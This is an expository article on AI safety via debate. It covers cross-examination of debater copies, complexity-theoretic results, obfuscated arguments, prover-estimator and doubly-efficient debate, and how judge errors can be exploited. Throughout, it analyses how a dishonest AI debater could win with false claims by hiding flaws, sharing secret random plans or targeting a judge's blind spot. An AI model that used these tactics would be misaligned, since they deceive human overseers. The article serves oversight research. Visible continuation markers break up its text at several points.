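A judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters also have to use imprecise words. If a claim has only two possible meanings, the honest debater can ask which one their opponent meant. Ambiguity becomes a serious problem when a claim has more possible meanings than the debaters can rule out in the space they have.

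Hintikka's game avoids this, because the model fixes what R(x, y) means before anyone moves.

### Questioning a copy from earlier in the debate

Cross-examination lets a debater question an earlier version of the opponent. Under the team's rules, Bob asks a question of up to 200 characters about something Alice wrote. A copy of Alice, made just after she wrote it, answers within the same limit. The copy knows nothing that happened later. Bob can ask the same question about ten times, using a fresh copy each time, and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

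One of the team's examples is about primes. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the second count, she can say the range includes 5, so it contains 5 and 7. If he disputes the addition, she can say the range starts after 5, so she hasn't counted 5 twice.

Bob asks a copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument he will dispute.

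| What the copies answer | What Bob does |
|---|---|
| It includes 5 | Disputes the addition, because Alice has counted 5 twice |
| It doesn't include 5 | Disputes the second count, because only 7 is left |
| Some say one thing and some the other | Shows the judge two contradictory answers |
| They refuse to say | Rephrases the question, then shows the judge the refusal |

In the team's version, the copy answers that the range doesn't include 5, and the debate ends with the judge deciding how many primes there are from 6 to 10.

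People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested substitutes. In one, a debater who gets a surprising answer can send the debate back to the round in question. The opponent commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. This relies on debaters acting in good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

Another substitute uses teams of two. Alice's partner waits outside, then reads the debate only up to the disputed words and answers the same question. If Bob's partner can tell which answer came from Alice's partner, Bob's team wins. A commenter on the report pointed out that a random guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning the debate should challenge. The researchers had not tested this version. They called cross-examination promising on several practical examples, which is much weaker evidence than a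 measured improvement in judges' accuracy.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The theoretical argument starts from the halving method used to prove the PSPACE theorem. This method works only if Alice can write down the program's full state at each midpoint.

Suppose instead that the program runs for 2ⁿ steps and its memory is larger than the whole transcript. Alice can describe each state only vaguely. After a few rounds, the descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may each fit exponentially many states. Some possible middle states are consistent with the start and others with the end, even if none is consistent with both. Whichever half Bob disputes, Alice can choose a middle state that makes that half look correct.

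Cross-examination removes this freedom. Bob can ask a copy of Alice, made at the start of the debate, for the value of any memory bit at any step. Suppose that for every bit at every step, her copies give one value more than half the time. These values form a complete, though unwritten, record of the computation. If the final state is wrong, at least one step in this record must be wrong. Bob can use the halving method to reach that step, assuming he can predict what the copies would say.

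A single step involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If Alice reports the bits as recorded, the judge sees the mistake. If she changes one, Bob puts the same question to several copies of her from the start of the debate and will probably get an answer that contradicts her.

This covers a computation with only one correct run. NEXP also allows a program to guess, and then Alice's record has to include the guesses. For example, suppose the countries in the previous section's map-colouring game have names of 100 bits, which allows about 10³⁰ countries, and a short program computes which ones are neighbours. Alice claims that three colours are enough to give neighbours different colours. Bob asks one copy of her for the colour of a country and another copy for the colour of one of its neighbours.

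If the claim is true, Alice can fix a correct colouring and have every copy answer from it. If the claim is false, any fixed colouring gives two neighbours the same colour, and Bob asks about those two. If her copies don't follow a fixed colouring, he can ask several of them about the same country. The judge only has to read two names and two colours.

As in the original game, this works because the second copy doesn't know the first question. *Debate is efficient with your time* uses the name cross-examination for a protocol that hides no information and stays within PSPACE/poly.

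The argument doesn't settle whether NEXP is strictly larger than PSPACE. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### The same change in logic

Restricting what each variable may depend on has the same effect on Boolean formulas. In a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), a "there is" variable may depend on every "for every" variable before it. A dependency quantified Boolean formula (DQBF) instead lists the variables that each "there is" variable may depend on. For example, in ∀a∀b∃u(a)∃v(b), followed by a condition on the four bits, u may depend only on a and v only on b. *Reducing NEXP-complete problems to DQBF* (2022) defines truth for these formulas by Skolem functions, as Hintikka does for his sentences.

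Deciding whether a QBF is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem from the case for debate. Deciding whether a DQBF is true is NEXP-complete, according to *Better Extension Variables in DQBF via Independence* (2025). *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) traces DQBF to Peterson and Reif's 1979 work and credits the NEXP result to Peterson, Reif and Azhar. Their paper, *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (2001), extends alternating Turing machines to games in which several players each see only part of what has happened.

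An algorithm that evaluates a QBF can reuse its memory because the verifier's best reply to one choice doesn't affect her reply to another. In a DQBF, she must give the same v in every case with the same b, whatever a is, so the algorithm can't discard one case before it starts the next. The obvious proof that a DQBF is true is a full table of its Skolem functions. The table for a function of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so the proof is exponentially long, which NEXP allows.

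*On Quantified Propositional Logics and the Exponential Time Hierarchy* (2016) points out that DQBF and independence-friendly logic both limit what Skolem functions may depend on. Questioning separate copies of a debater imposes the same limit. If one copy hears question a and another hears only question b, the second copy's answer can't depend on a, just as (∃v/∀a) requires. This also blocks the signalling described in the previous section, because the second copy can't read anything the first one wrote.

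Complexity theorists studied this kind of hiding long before AI debate. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) characterised NEXP in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* by games before a polynomial-time referee in which players have imperfect information or imperfect recall, meaning that they forget things they once knew. Feigenbaum (1998) cautions in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* that this match is less robust than the one between PSPACE and perfect-information games. Perfect-information games stay at PSPACE under many rule changes, but no known class fits imperfect-information games as well. Designers who add hidden information to debate therefore can't assume that a small rule change will leave its power unchanged.

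### When Bob doesn't know what Alice's copies will say

A small game shows what cross-examination needs. Bob chooses two bits, a and b, and gives a to one copy of Alice and b to another. Each copy answers 0 or 1. If both bits are 1, Alice wins if the answers differ. In the other three cases, she wins if they match.

Alice could always win if she saw both bits, but separate copies of her that each see only one bit can't. To win in the first three cases, the copies must give matching answers, which requires all of their prepared answers to be the same. They then also match when both bits are 1, and Alice loses. The formula "for all a and b there are u(a) and v(b) that win" is therefore not true.

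Bob has no winning strategy either, because no single choice of bits beats all of Alice's plans. If both copies always answer 0, he wins only by choosing a = b = 1. But Alice has another plan that fails only when a = b = 0, and two others that each fail in only one of the cases where a and b differ.

The argument for NEXP avoids this problem by assuming that Bob knows Alice's plan, so he always picks the case where it fails. If Alice secretly picks one of the four plans at random, Bob catches her only a quarter of the time, and she wins 75% of debates with a false claim. In this small game, Bob could learn her plan by first asking each copy about both possible bits, but he couldn't ask about all 10³⁰ countries on the large map.

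Barnes and colleagues justify the assumption by saying the two debaters are copies of each other, so each knows whatever the other knows. This seems optimistic for trained systems, because two copies of a model may work on different parts of a problem, and Bob may not have worked out what Alice has.

The logic has a related gap between showing that a formula isn't true and giving Bob one strategy that always wins. In the two-bit game, showing that the formula isn't true only means showing that every plan fails somewhere. According to *Model Checking and Validity in Propositional and Modal Inclusion Logics* (2016), deciding that a DQBF is *not* true is complete for coNEXP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have exponentially long proofs.

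#### Plans made in advance

Copies can agree on a plan before they separate. Cross-examination relies on this, because it lets an honest Alice answer consistently. But a plan is dangerous when Bob can't predict it. If Alice secretly tosses coins and shares the results with all her copies, they can all pick the same one of the four plans at random, which guarantees her a 75% chance of winning.

If each copy tosses its own coin, she can guarantee only 50%. To match more than half the time in each of the first three cases, all the prepared answers must be biased toward the same value. They would then also match more than half the time when both bits are 1, when they should differ. A designer can therefore limit a dishonest debater by preventing her copies from sharing secret random numbers.

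#### Random answers

A debater who answers at random is easy to expose. If ten copies each toss a fair coin to answer a yes-or-no question, they all agree only once in 512 tries on average. But an honest debater can also be inconsistent. If it answers wrongly 1% of the time, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one of ten copies will be wrong. Since the questioner chooses which answers to show, a judge who treats any contradiction as proof of lying would sometimes punish an honest debater for a rare mistake.

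Barnes and colleagues worry that training may not converge, because a debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent yet predictable to its own copies. They compare this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they choose the same move. A team that always plays rock can be beaten by one that always plays paper, but teammates who choose at random separately match only a third of the time. They think such a game has no equilibrium. The minimax theorem from the previous section doesn't help, because it assumes that a player can choose a complete strategy at random, and these teammates can't choose one together in secret.

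### Private conversations with the judge

The judge could also question each debater in private. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied this in 1997, in a model where a polynomial-time judge exchanges private messages with two competing provers who have unlimited computing power. The prover who is right follows the protocol, and the other may do anything. Kol and Raz (2014) summarise the results in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*. One round of private messages can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and polynomially many rounds can decide exactly those in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is contained in NEXP.

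Privacy therefore reduces the number of rounds as well as adding power, since the open debates of the PSPACE theorem use polynomially many statements. Kol and Raz propose using private questions to check work by two competing cloud companies, assuming at least one is reliable.

| What stays hidden | Problems the judge can decide | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | PSPACE | Both debaters play perfectly |
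| Each debater's exchange with the judge, for one round | PSPACE | The debater who is right follows the protocol |
| Each debater's exchange with the judge, for polynomially many rounds | EXP | The debater who is right follows the protocol |
| A debater's answers from that debater's own copies | NEXP | The opponent can predict the copies |

The EXP result is hard to apply to human judges. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, its proof uses arithmetisation, which turns a logical formula into a polynomial. The judge then evaluates the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. This is possible if the judge is a known algorithm, but we have no such polynomial for a person's judgement on a question about physics. Cross-examination suits human judges better because it needs only direct questions.

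### When debaters don't know each other's evidence

Hiding the debaters' evidence from each other usually makes the judge's task harder. Heckett and Conitzer compare debates where each side knows what evidence the other could submit with debates where it doesn't. The random ranking in the minimum-wage example, which picks the wrong side about 0.2% of the time, works even when the economists don't know each other's options.

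If they do know, the politician can use a better rule. The politician marks a random 0.45% of the possible submissions for each side, then tosses a coin in advance for every pair of marked submissions to decide which would win. A marked submission always beats an unmarked one. The economist who is right will have about 162 marked sets on average, and the other will usually have none or one.

Suppose the economist who is wrong has one marked set and the economist who is right has only ten. The chance that all ten coin tosses favoured the one who is wrong is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the economist who is right can pick a set that is sure to win, but only if they know which set they have to beat. For the full example, Heckett and Conitzer calculate an error of at most 0.0035%, about a fiftieth of the error with the random ranking.

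The gap grows with the imbalance in evidence. Let r be the number of options the right side has for every option on the wrong side. With common knowledge, the best error shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/r. With private information, the random ranking has an error of 1/(r + 1), and in some games no rule has an error below 1/(2r).

Without common knowledge, extra evidence can hurt the side that is right. Suppose the side that should lose has only one move in rock-paper-scissors, and the side that should win has only the move that beats it. The judge can then always pick the right winner. If we give the side that should win all three moves, it no longer knows which one to play, and every judging rule picks the wrong winner at least a sixth of the time.

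These results depend on strong assumptions. Each debater makes one submission without seeing the other's, and the judge can verify both. The judge also knows how likely each possible situation is and commits to a rule before the debate. In the private version, each debater knows whether they ought to win. Even then, deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete.

Bob needs to know as much as possible about Alice in cross-examination too. Hiding information helps when it stops a liar from tailoring an answer, but it can also stop an honest debater from finding the right reply.

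### Winning without revealing the witness

In Hintikka's game, the verifier defends "there is an x" by naming x, but a company may want to defend such a claim while keeping x secret. Suppose its AI has designed a drug molecule, and a business partner wants evidence that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests. The company would like to prove that such a molecule exists without revealing its structure. Cryptographers call the secret object a witness, and call a proof zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

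Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that debate can't do this for every claim that depends on outside tests or judgements. Their proof uses a table of random bits with 2ᵐ rows and m columns. Each row can represent a molecule and each column a test, with 0 for a pass. Alice claims that some molecule passes every test. With m = 20 there are about a million molecules, each with about a one in a million chance of passing all 20 tests, so about 37% of the time none does.

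If no molecule passes every test, a cheating Alice can pick one at random, pretend that it passed, and otherwise do what an honest Alice would do with one that had passed. The judge can discover the lie only by looking up a result for that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. So a judge who can catch cheats must also learn the structure when Alice is honest, no matter how much time the judge has.

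Adding Bob doesn't solve the problem. If he knows the molecule, he can tell the judge. If he doesn't, we can treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker, and the same argument shows that together they must learn the structure. The result rules out even a weak form of privacy, in which they may learn something about the molecule but can't work out all of it.

The proof assumes random, independent test results and shows only that no method works for every such claim. Real molecules follow chemical patterns, so privacy may still be possible for particular questions.

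Chiesa and colleagues also offer a way around the result. The laboratory digitally signs each test result. Alice can then use standard cryptography to prove that she holds a valid set of signed passes for one molecule, without revealing the results or the molecule. This method needs no opponent, but it requires certain hash functions to be secure. Everyone also has to trust the laboratory, which sees the molecule, to sign only genuine results and protect its signing key.

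## Debaters who cannot find the winning move

In Hintikka's game, a sentence is true if the verifier has a winning strategy, even if nobody could ever find it. A debater has to find the strategy in a reasonable amount of time.

### Players limited to strategies they can compute

Logicians have sometimes proposed counting only some of the mathematically possible strategies. *Changing a semantics* notes that Hintikka suggested allowing only definable strategies. Another natural restriction is to computable strategies, those a computer program could carry out.

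If a debater cannot find the winning move, the other side can win. Suppose the verifier claims that every computer program either eventually stops or runs forever. The falsifier names a program, and the verifier picks one half of the claim. If she picks "stops", she has to name a number of steps within which the program stops. If she picks "runs forever", the falsifier has to name such a number. Running the program for that many steps settles who wins.

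The claim that every program either stops or runs forever is true, and the verifier has a winning strategy in Hintikka's sense, which is to pick the correct half of the claim for each program. But a program that carried out this strategy could decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The falsifier has no winning strategy either, because the verifier might answer correctly for whichever program the falsifier names. The game is therefore no longer determined once the players are limited to computable strategies.

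Restrictions like this can also make a logic harder to work with. *Changing a semantics* cites Andrzej Mostowski's result that first-order logic is no longer complete if we restrict models, rather than strategies, by allowing only those whose relations are computable. Some sentences that hold in all the allowed models then have no proof.

In a debate with finitely many possible statements, every strategy is computable, because a program could look up each reply in a table. But the table would be far too big, so debaters are limited by time rather than by Turing computability.

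*Semantic Games for Algorithmic Players* (Genot and Jacot, 2012) describes players with these more practical limits. Its games test whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Abelard describes, piece by piece, a situation in which the premises hold, and Eloise has to show that the conclusion holds there too. Both plan only part of their play, cannot foresee all of each other's questions, and prefer the shorter of two strategies that they expect to lead to the same result.

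Suppose the premises are "p or q" and "not p", and the conclusion is q. Abelard asks Eloise to state q. She won't state it before he does, so she asks him which half of "p or q" is true. If he says p, she asks him to state "not p", and he gives up this attempt because he would contradict himself. He starts again and says q, which she repeats. He has now tried both answers, so the conclusion follows.

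Genot and Jacot prove that Eloise can win with a simple, systematic strategy of this kind exactly when the conclusion follows from the premises. Otherwise, the game may never end. Even when the conclusion follows, the game can take extremely long unless Eloise thinks of a good lemma, an intermediate claim that shortens the argument. No mechanical method can always find the best lemma. They also show that a version of Hintikka's game is the special case with no premises, in which Nature picks a model and answers Eloise's questions about atomic statements.

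These players don't need insight because Abelard can restart until he has tried every branch. A debate follows only one branch, so Bob has to pick the right one the first time.

Irving and colleagues compare limited capacity to imperfect information, and the comparison makes sense here. A player who can't see a move has to respond the same way whatever it was. Similarly, a player who is short of time has to respond the same way to any two positions they can't tell apart before time runs out.

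### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and colleagues met this problem in their experiments with human debaters, after they had introduced cross-examination. They found some arguments too "big" for either debater to understand. Under their rules, the judge assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw. A dishonest debater could therefore make a very large argument with a small mistake in it. The honest debater might know the argument contained a mistake, but would lose if they couldn't find it. Researchers now call this an obfuscated argument.

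*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that it credits to Barnes. Let x be the product of two large random primes. Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers smaller than x into ranges and says that none contains a factor of x. When Bob picks a range, she divides it into smaller ranges and says the same about those, until they reach a single number that the judge can test.

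Bob can easily find out that x isn't prime. If x is an odd prime, 2^(x−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by x. When x is 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. We don't learn from this that its factors are 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test refines the idea and is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. But no known method finds the factors in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

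Both debaters therefore know that one of Alice's claims is false, but neither knows which. Irving and colleagues' central claim was that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Here Alice can lie without doing any work, but Bob has to factor x to refute her.

In Hintikka's game for "no number between 1 and x divides x", the falsifier has a winning strategy, which is to name a factor. The strategy would fit on a page, but Bob can't find it.

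For this question, Bob could instead present the Miller–Rabin test as his own argument. This doesn't solve the general problem, because the judge would have two long arguments and neither debater could point to a flaw in the other's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation appeared in earlier experiments without anyone planning it, which suggests training could produce it too.

### Why Bob is playing Matching Pennies

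We can use the Matching Pennies game from the section on hidden moves to work out Bob's chances. This comparison is original analysis, not a published result.

Suppose Alice's claim is a conjunction of n parts, exactly one of which is false, and Bob can't compute anything in time that makes one part look more suspicious than the others. Let x be the index of the false part and y the index of the part he challenges. He catches Alice only if y = x, but he can't make y depend on x. So he is in the same position as the verifier in ∀x(∃y/∀x) x = y on a model with n objects.

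As in that game, the best chance of winning Bob can guarantee is 1/n. He has a winning strategy in the semantic game for Alice's claim, but in the game he can actually play, Alice wins with her false claim 90% of the time if it has ten parts. If she can hide the flaw among ten parts at each of three levels, she wins 999 debates out of 1,000.

Unlike a player who can't see a move, Bob can improve his chance with more computing power. For example, if he uses it to rule out half of the parts, his chance doubles.

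The judge can't solve the problem by changing the burden of proof, because a debate over a flawed argument can look the same in the transcript as a debate over a sound one. If the judge accepts arguments that nobody can refute, Alice can win with a flawed one. If the judge rejects them, she loses with a sound one of the same size.

### Doubly-efficient debate: writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in small steps. The simplest version resembles the circuit protocol from the case for debate, with the steps of an agreed procedure in place of gates. Bob can find a wrong step by redoing the steps in order, and the judge checks only that one.

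In the factoring example, Alice would have to write out every division instead of covering a huge range with a single unsupported sentence. If x has 2,048 bits, there are about 2^1,024 possible factors up to its square root, so she could never finish.

If the procedure takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The result also covers cases where Alice proposes a plan and then justifies it, provided a person could in principle check the whole justification. Both debaters must be able to predict very accurately what people would say at each step.

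People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper has a second protocol for judgements that vary at random. In its example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step, Alice leaves out a study because she predicts that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes her prediction, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

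This protocol requires that small errors in individual judgements don't add up to a large error in the final answer. In the paper, this means that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kε, for some number K. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can increase that rate.

The number of human judgements is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on T, but it is still large. With K = 1, the constants in the written protocol allow Alice an error of only a sixth of a percentage point, and checking this takes about 20 million judgements. The paper's Lean-verified version uses different constants.

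The main drawback is that Alice has to write everything out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a computer program. The system would need to document every part of the code fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original form of debate, the debaters could skip almost all of this. The 2023 paper leaves open whether an honest debater can have an efficient strategy when the full argument is too long for any person to check.

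### Prover-estimator debate: making Alice find the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, keeps the branching structure but changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability that each part is true. Alice must then pick a part where she thinks his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part until the judge decides a leaf claim.

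Suppose Alice's claim has ten parts and one of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob assigns each part a 90% chance of being true. He can still say the whole claim is certainly false, because he also assigns probabilities to combinations of answers, and he assigns zero probability to the combination in which all ten are true.

Alice now has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If the judge could check the part she picks directly, she would gain 0.1 points by saying "too low" about a true part and lose 0.9 points by saying it about the false one. She would gain nothing on average by picking at random, and could gain only by knowing where the flaw is, so hiding it from both debaters no longer helps her.

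An honest Alice who knows the answer to every part can always exploit Bob's mistakes. She picks the part where he is furthest from the truth and follows his error down the tree. Either Bob corrects himself at some level, which makes his estimates inconsistent, or the judge shows at the end that he was wrong. The stakes grow at each level, so what she gains then outweighs any earlier losses.

#### Why the argument has to be stable

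This works only if Bob can't hide a large error in the main claim by making tiny errors in the parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim changes with probability at most ρε. A claim that joins ten true parts with "and" has ρ = 10. If exactly one part, chosen at random each time, is wrong, then each part has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the whole claim is always false.

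An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win, but Bob can stop a dishonest Alice without one. The protocol therefore rejects a true claim if Alice can support it only with an unstable argument. This mistake is safer than accepting a false claim, but it limits which questions debate can answer.

The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

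#### An efficient Bob exists, but someone has to find him

The proof that Bob can defend himself starts with estimates that treat all combinations of answers as equally likely. It adjusts these estimates whenever Alice could run a test that distinguishes them from the truth. It needs only a limited number of adjustments, so Bob doesn't need to be much more powerful than Alice.

Nobody could carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that an efficient Bob exists, but training still has to find him. Hintikka's definition has the same gap between a strategy existing and someone finding it, but the gap is milder here because Bob's strategy takes little compute to use.

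The bound on Bob's effort also grows quickly with q, the number of parts at each level. It contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten. For an argument with 99 parts, the factor would be about 10^89, so Alice has to use only a few parts at a time.

The guarantee also applies to Alice's average payoff over many questions, when Bob has adapted to her particular strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training.

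### Fractional block sensitivity: limiting how fragile an argument can be

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems in October 2026. Everyone first agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as "all of them must hold" or "most of them must hold". At each level, Alice lists her sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too fragile, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the rule, and the debate continues with that one. After d levels, the judge decides a leaf claim.

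Fractional block sensitivity measures fragility, and it equals the ρ in the definition of stability. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if being wrong about exactly those sub-claims would reverse Alice's main answer. If each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, ρ is the smallest total weight for which the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Bob picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's main answer is wrong, the sub-claims she got wrong must form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would give the right answer. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

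Alice then has to defend a false claim at the next level, and the same argument applies. After d levels, there is at least a ρ^−d chance that she has already lost or is defending a false leaf claim, which the judge will reject. Bob only needs to understand how the main claim depends on its sub-claims, and never needs to know which of them are false.

#### Two thirds of the evidence

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support her answer, and says that 66 do. If her main claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues give ρ = 4 for the general case, in which Alice says that two thirds of the sub-claims are true. At least a sixth of all the sub-claims must then be wrong, which is a quarter of the two thirds she says are true.

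If the argument has three levels like this, Bob's chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/4³ = 1/64 in each run. Alice's chance of defending a false claim through 191 runs is therefore at most (63/64)^191, which is just under 5%. An honest Alice never loses, provided the judge is always right about leaf claims, so a single loss shows that her claim is false.

The table compares this with other claims about 99 sub-claims, again with three levels. It rounds ρ up to a whole number.

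| Rule | Alice says | Fewest errors that reverse the answer | ρ | Minimum chance of catching her per run | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most must hold | All 99 hold | 50 | 2 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| Most must hold | 66 of 99 hold | 17 | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| Most must hold | 50 of 99 hold | 1 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |
| All must hold | All 99 hold | 1 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

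Fragility depends on what Alice says as well as on the rule. A majority of 50 out of 99 is almost as fragile as an "and", because a single mistake reverses it.

For the "and", the protocol saves no judgements. The full tree has 970,299 leaf claims, and checking them all would take about a third as many judgements as the random runs. With 66 papers out of 99, the judge needs only 191 judgements for a tree of the same size.

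The Matching Pennies calculation is a special case of this result. Suppose Alice secretly picks a sensitive block and Bob picks a sub-claim, and he wins if his pick is in her block. Li and colleagues don't describe it this way, but their proofs imply that Bob can guarantee a 1/ρ chance of winning and that Alice can keep him from doing better, so 1/ρ is the value of this game. When Alice says that all n parts of an "and" are true, any single part forms a sensitive block by itself. The game is then Matching Pennies with n objects, and ρ = n.

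#### Which arguments are stable enough

A low ρ at each level helps only if the tree is also shallow. In the factoring example, Alice could divide each range in half, which gives ρ = 2. But reaching a single number would then take about 1,024 levels, so Bob's chance of finding the factor would be about 1 in 2^1,024.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that questions may fall into two groups. A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, but debaters could write it in Lean and let a computer check it. Debate could handle scientific conclusions, which usually rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

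Many safety questions seem to fit neither group. "This program contains no backdoor" is an "and" over every part of the program, and we may not be able to state it precisely enough for Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this for code by requiring many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one. That works for ordinary bugs but is less convincing for a flaw that someone designed to pass the tests.

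Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that we should distrust any argument that relies on vague human judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. This is a good reason not to accept such arguments, but it doesn't help someone who needs an answer to a question when those are the only arguments available.

Alice must also be able to solve every sub-claim in her tree. In return, the guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas the guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Applying doubly-efficient debate to the whole tree would leave the judge only one question to answer, but the debaters would have to work through all q^d leaf claims, which is usually impossible.

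### Why no protocol can do much better by only asking questions

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible for a given tree. They consider a checker who sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob's help, and can ask a limited number of questions about human judgement. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions to be right at least 95% of the time. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 58 questions, compared with 191 for the protocol.

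The proof relies on the fact that if a checker asks too few questions, there is always a set of leaf claims that the checker rarely asks about, but where changing the human judgements on just those claims would reverse the right answer to the main question. The checker usually doesn't notice such a change.

The proof assumes that each leaf claim is a different question. It also treats human judgement as a black box, so it doesn't cover methods that examine the judge's algorithm, such as the private-conversation protocols of the previous section. Li and colleagues doubt that such methods could work for people, but they hope that relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way might help, or that Bob could exploit the fact that Alice's computing power is also limited.

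Dividing up the question better would also help, because the lower bound applies to a particular tree. If Alice can find another tree with a smaller ρ or fewer levels, the protocol takes less work and the minimum number of questions falls.

### Learning to win without knowing the judge

Even if an efficient winning strategy exists, the debaters have to learn it from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, from November 2026, studies this process. For each question in a series, Alice proposes an answer, the two debaters argue over it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know what kinds of judge are possible but not which one they have, and they never see the true answers. The paper measures success by how many wrong answers Alice proposes.

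In one example, Alice and Bob repeatedly debate the same yes-or-no question, and Alice can use one of two arguments. If she uses the good argument, the judge reaches the right answer regardless of what Bob says, but if she uses the bad one, the judge accepts whatever Bob says. Alice starts with a random answer and argument, keeps them until she loses, and then tries another combination.

Suppose Bob always agrees with her. She has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If she does, she wins every debate and never corrects her mistake.

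Whether Bob has a reason to contradict Alice rather than agree with her depends on how the designers score him. If they count the debates he could lose in the worst case, every strategy is equally good, because an Alice with the right answer and the good argument beats him every time. The paper proposes scoring him on regret instead, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. His best strategy is then to contradict Alice, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the series is.

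In another example, debaters who compete can get half of the questions wrong even when they minimise regret, whereas debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. The paper suggests that training systems to cooperate might be a promising alternative to debate.

This comparison is limited as evidence against debate because the cooperating debaters both want Alice to give the right answer. Designers set debaters against each other because they can't assume this. The example still shows that competition can slow learning even when nobody starts out dishonest.

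The paper also questions whether computing power is the right way to think about AI systems' advantage over people. The advantage, it says, will probably come mostly from patterns in the world that the systems have learned and people haven't. If this is right, factoring may be a poor guide to which arguments debaters will fail to refute in practice. Bob might fail because he hasn't learned the relevant fact, and extra computing time might not help him.

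Wrong verdicts make learning harder still. The paper defines a debate learning dimension d as the number of mistakes that the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters makes in the worst case when every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, there are cases in which every pair of debaters makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. A method based on majority voting keeps the average number of mistakes to at most 16kd.

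In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each question, the error rate can eventually fall to the rate of wrong answers in the feedback. But in debate, the error rate may stay well above the rate of wrong verdicts no matter how long training continues.

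## Judges who err or see only part of the facts

In Hintikka's game, the model determines whether the final atomic statement is true, so the verdict on it cannot be wrong. In a debate, a judge decides the leaf claim and can get it wrong. Even a judge who rarely makes mistakes may be easy to fool, because the debaters choose which claim the judge has to decide.

### One error in a hundred claims

Suppose Alice correctly claims that all 100 welds in a pipeline are sound. The judge can tell from an X-ray whether a weld is sound, except at weld 37, where the judge always mistakes a harmless shadow for a crack. Bob knows this, so he disputes weld 37 and wins. Alice's true claim loses every debate this way, even though the judge is right about 99% of the leaf claims.

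The rules of the semantic game still apply in this example. The judge's verdicts amount to a second model, which differs from the real one in one atomic statement. "Every weld is sound" is true in the real model and false in the judge's model, so Bob has a winning strategy in the game he and Alice actually play.

Errors can also help Alice. Suppose all 100 welds are cracked and she claims that at least one is sound. If the judge mistakes one cracked weld for a sound one, she names that weld and wins.

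Bob's advantage in the original example depends on knowing where the judge goes wrong.

| The judge's errors | What Bob knows | How often Alice's true claim loses |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong about weld 37 | That the judge misreads weld 37 | Always |
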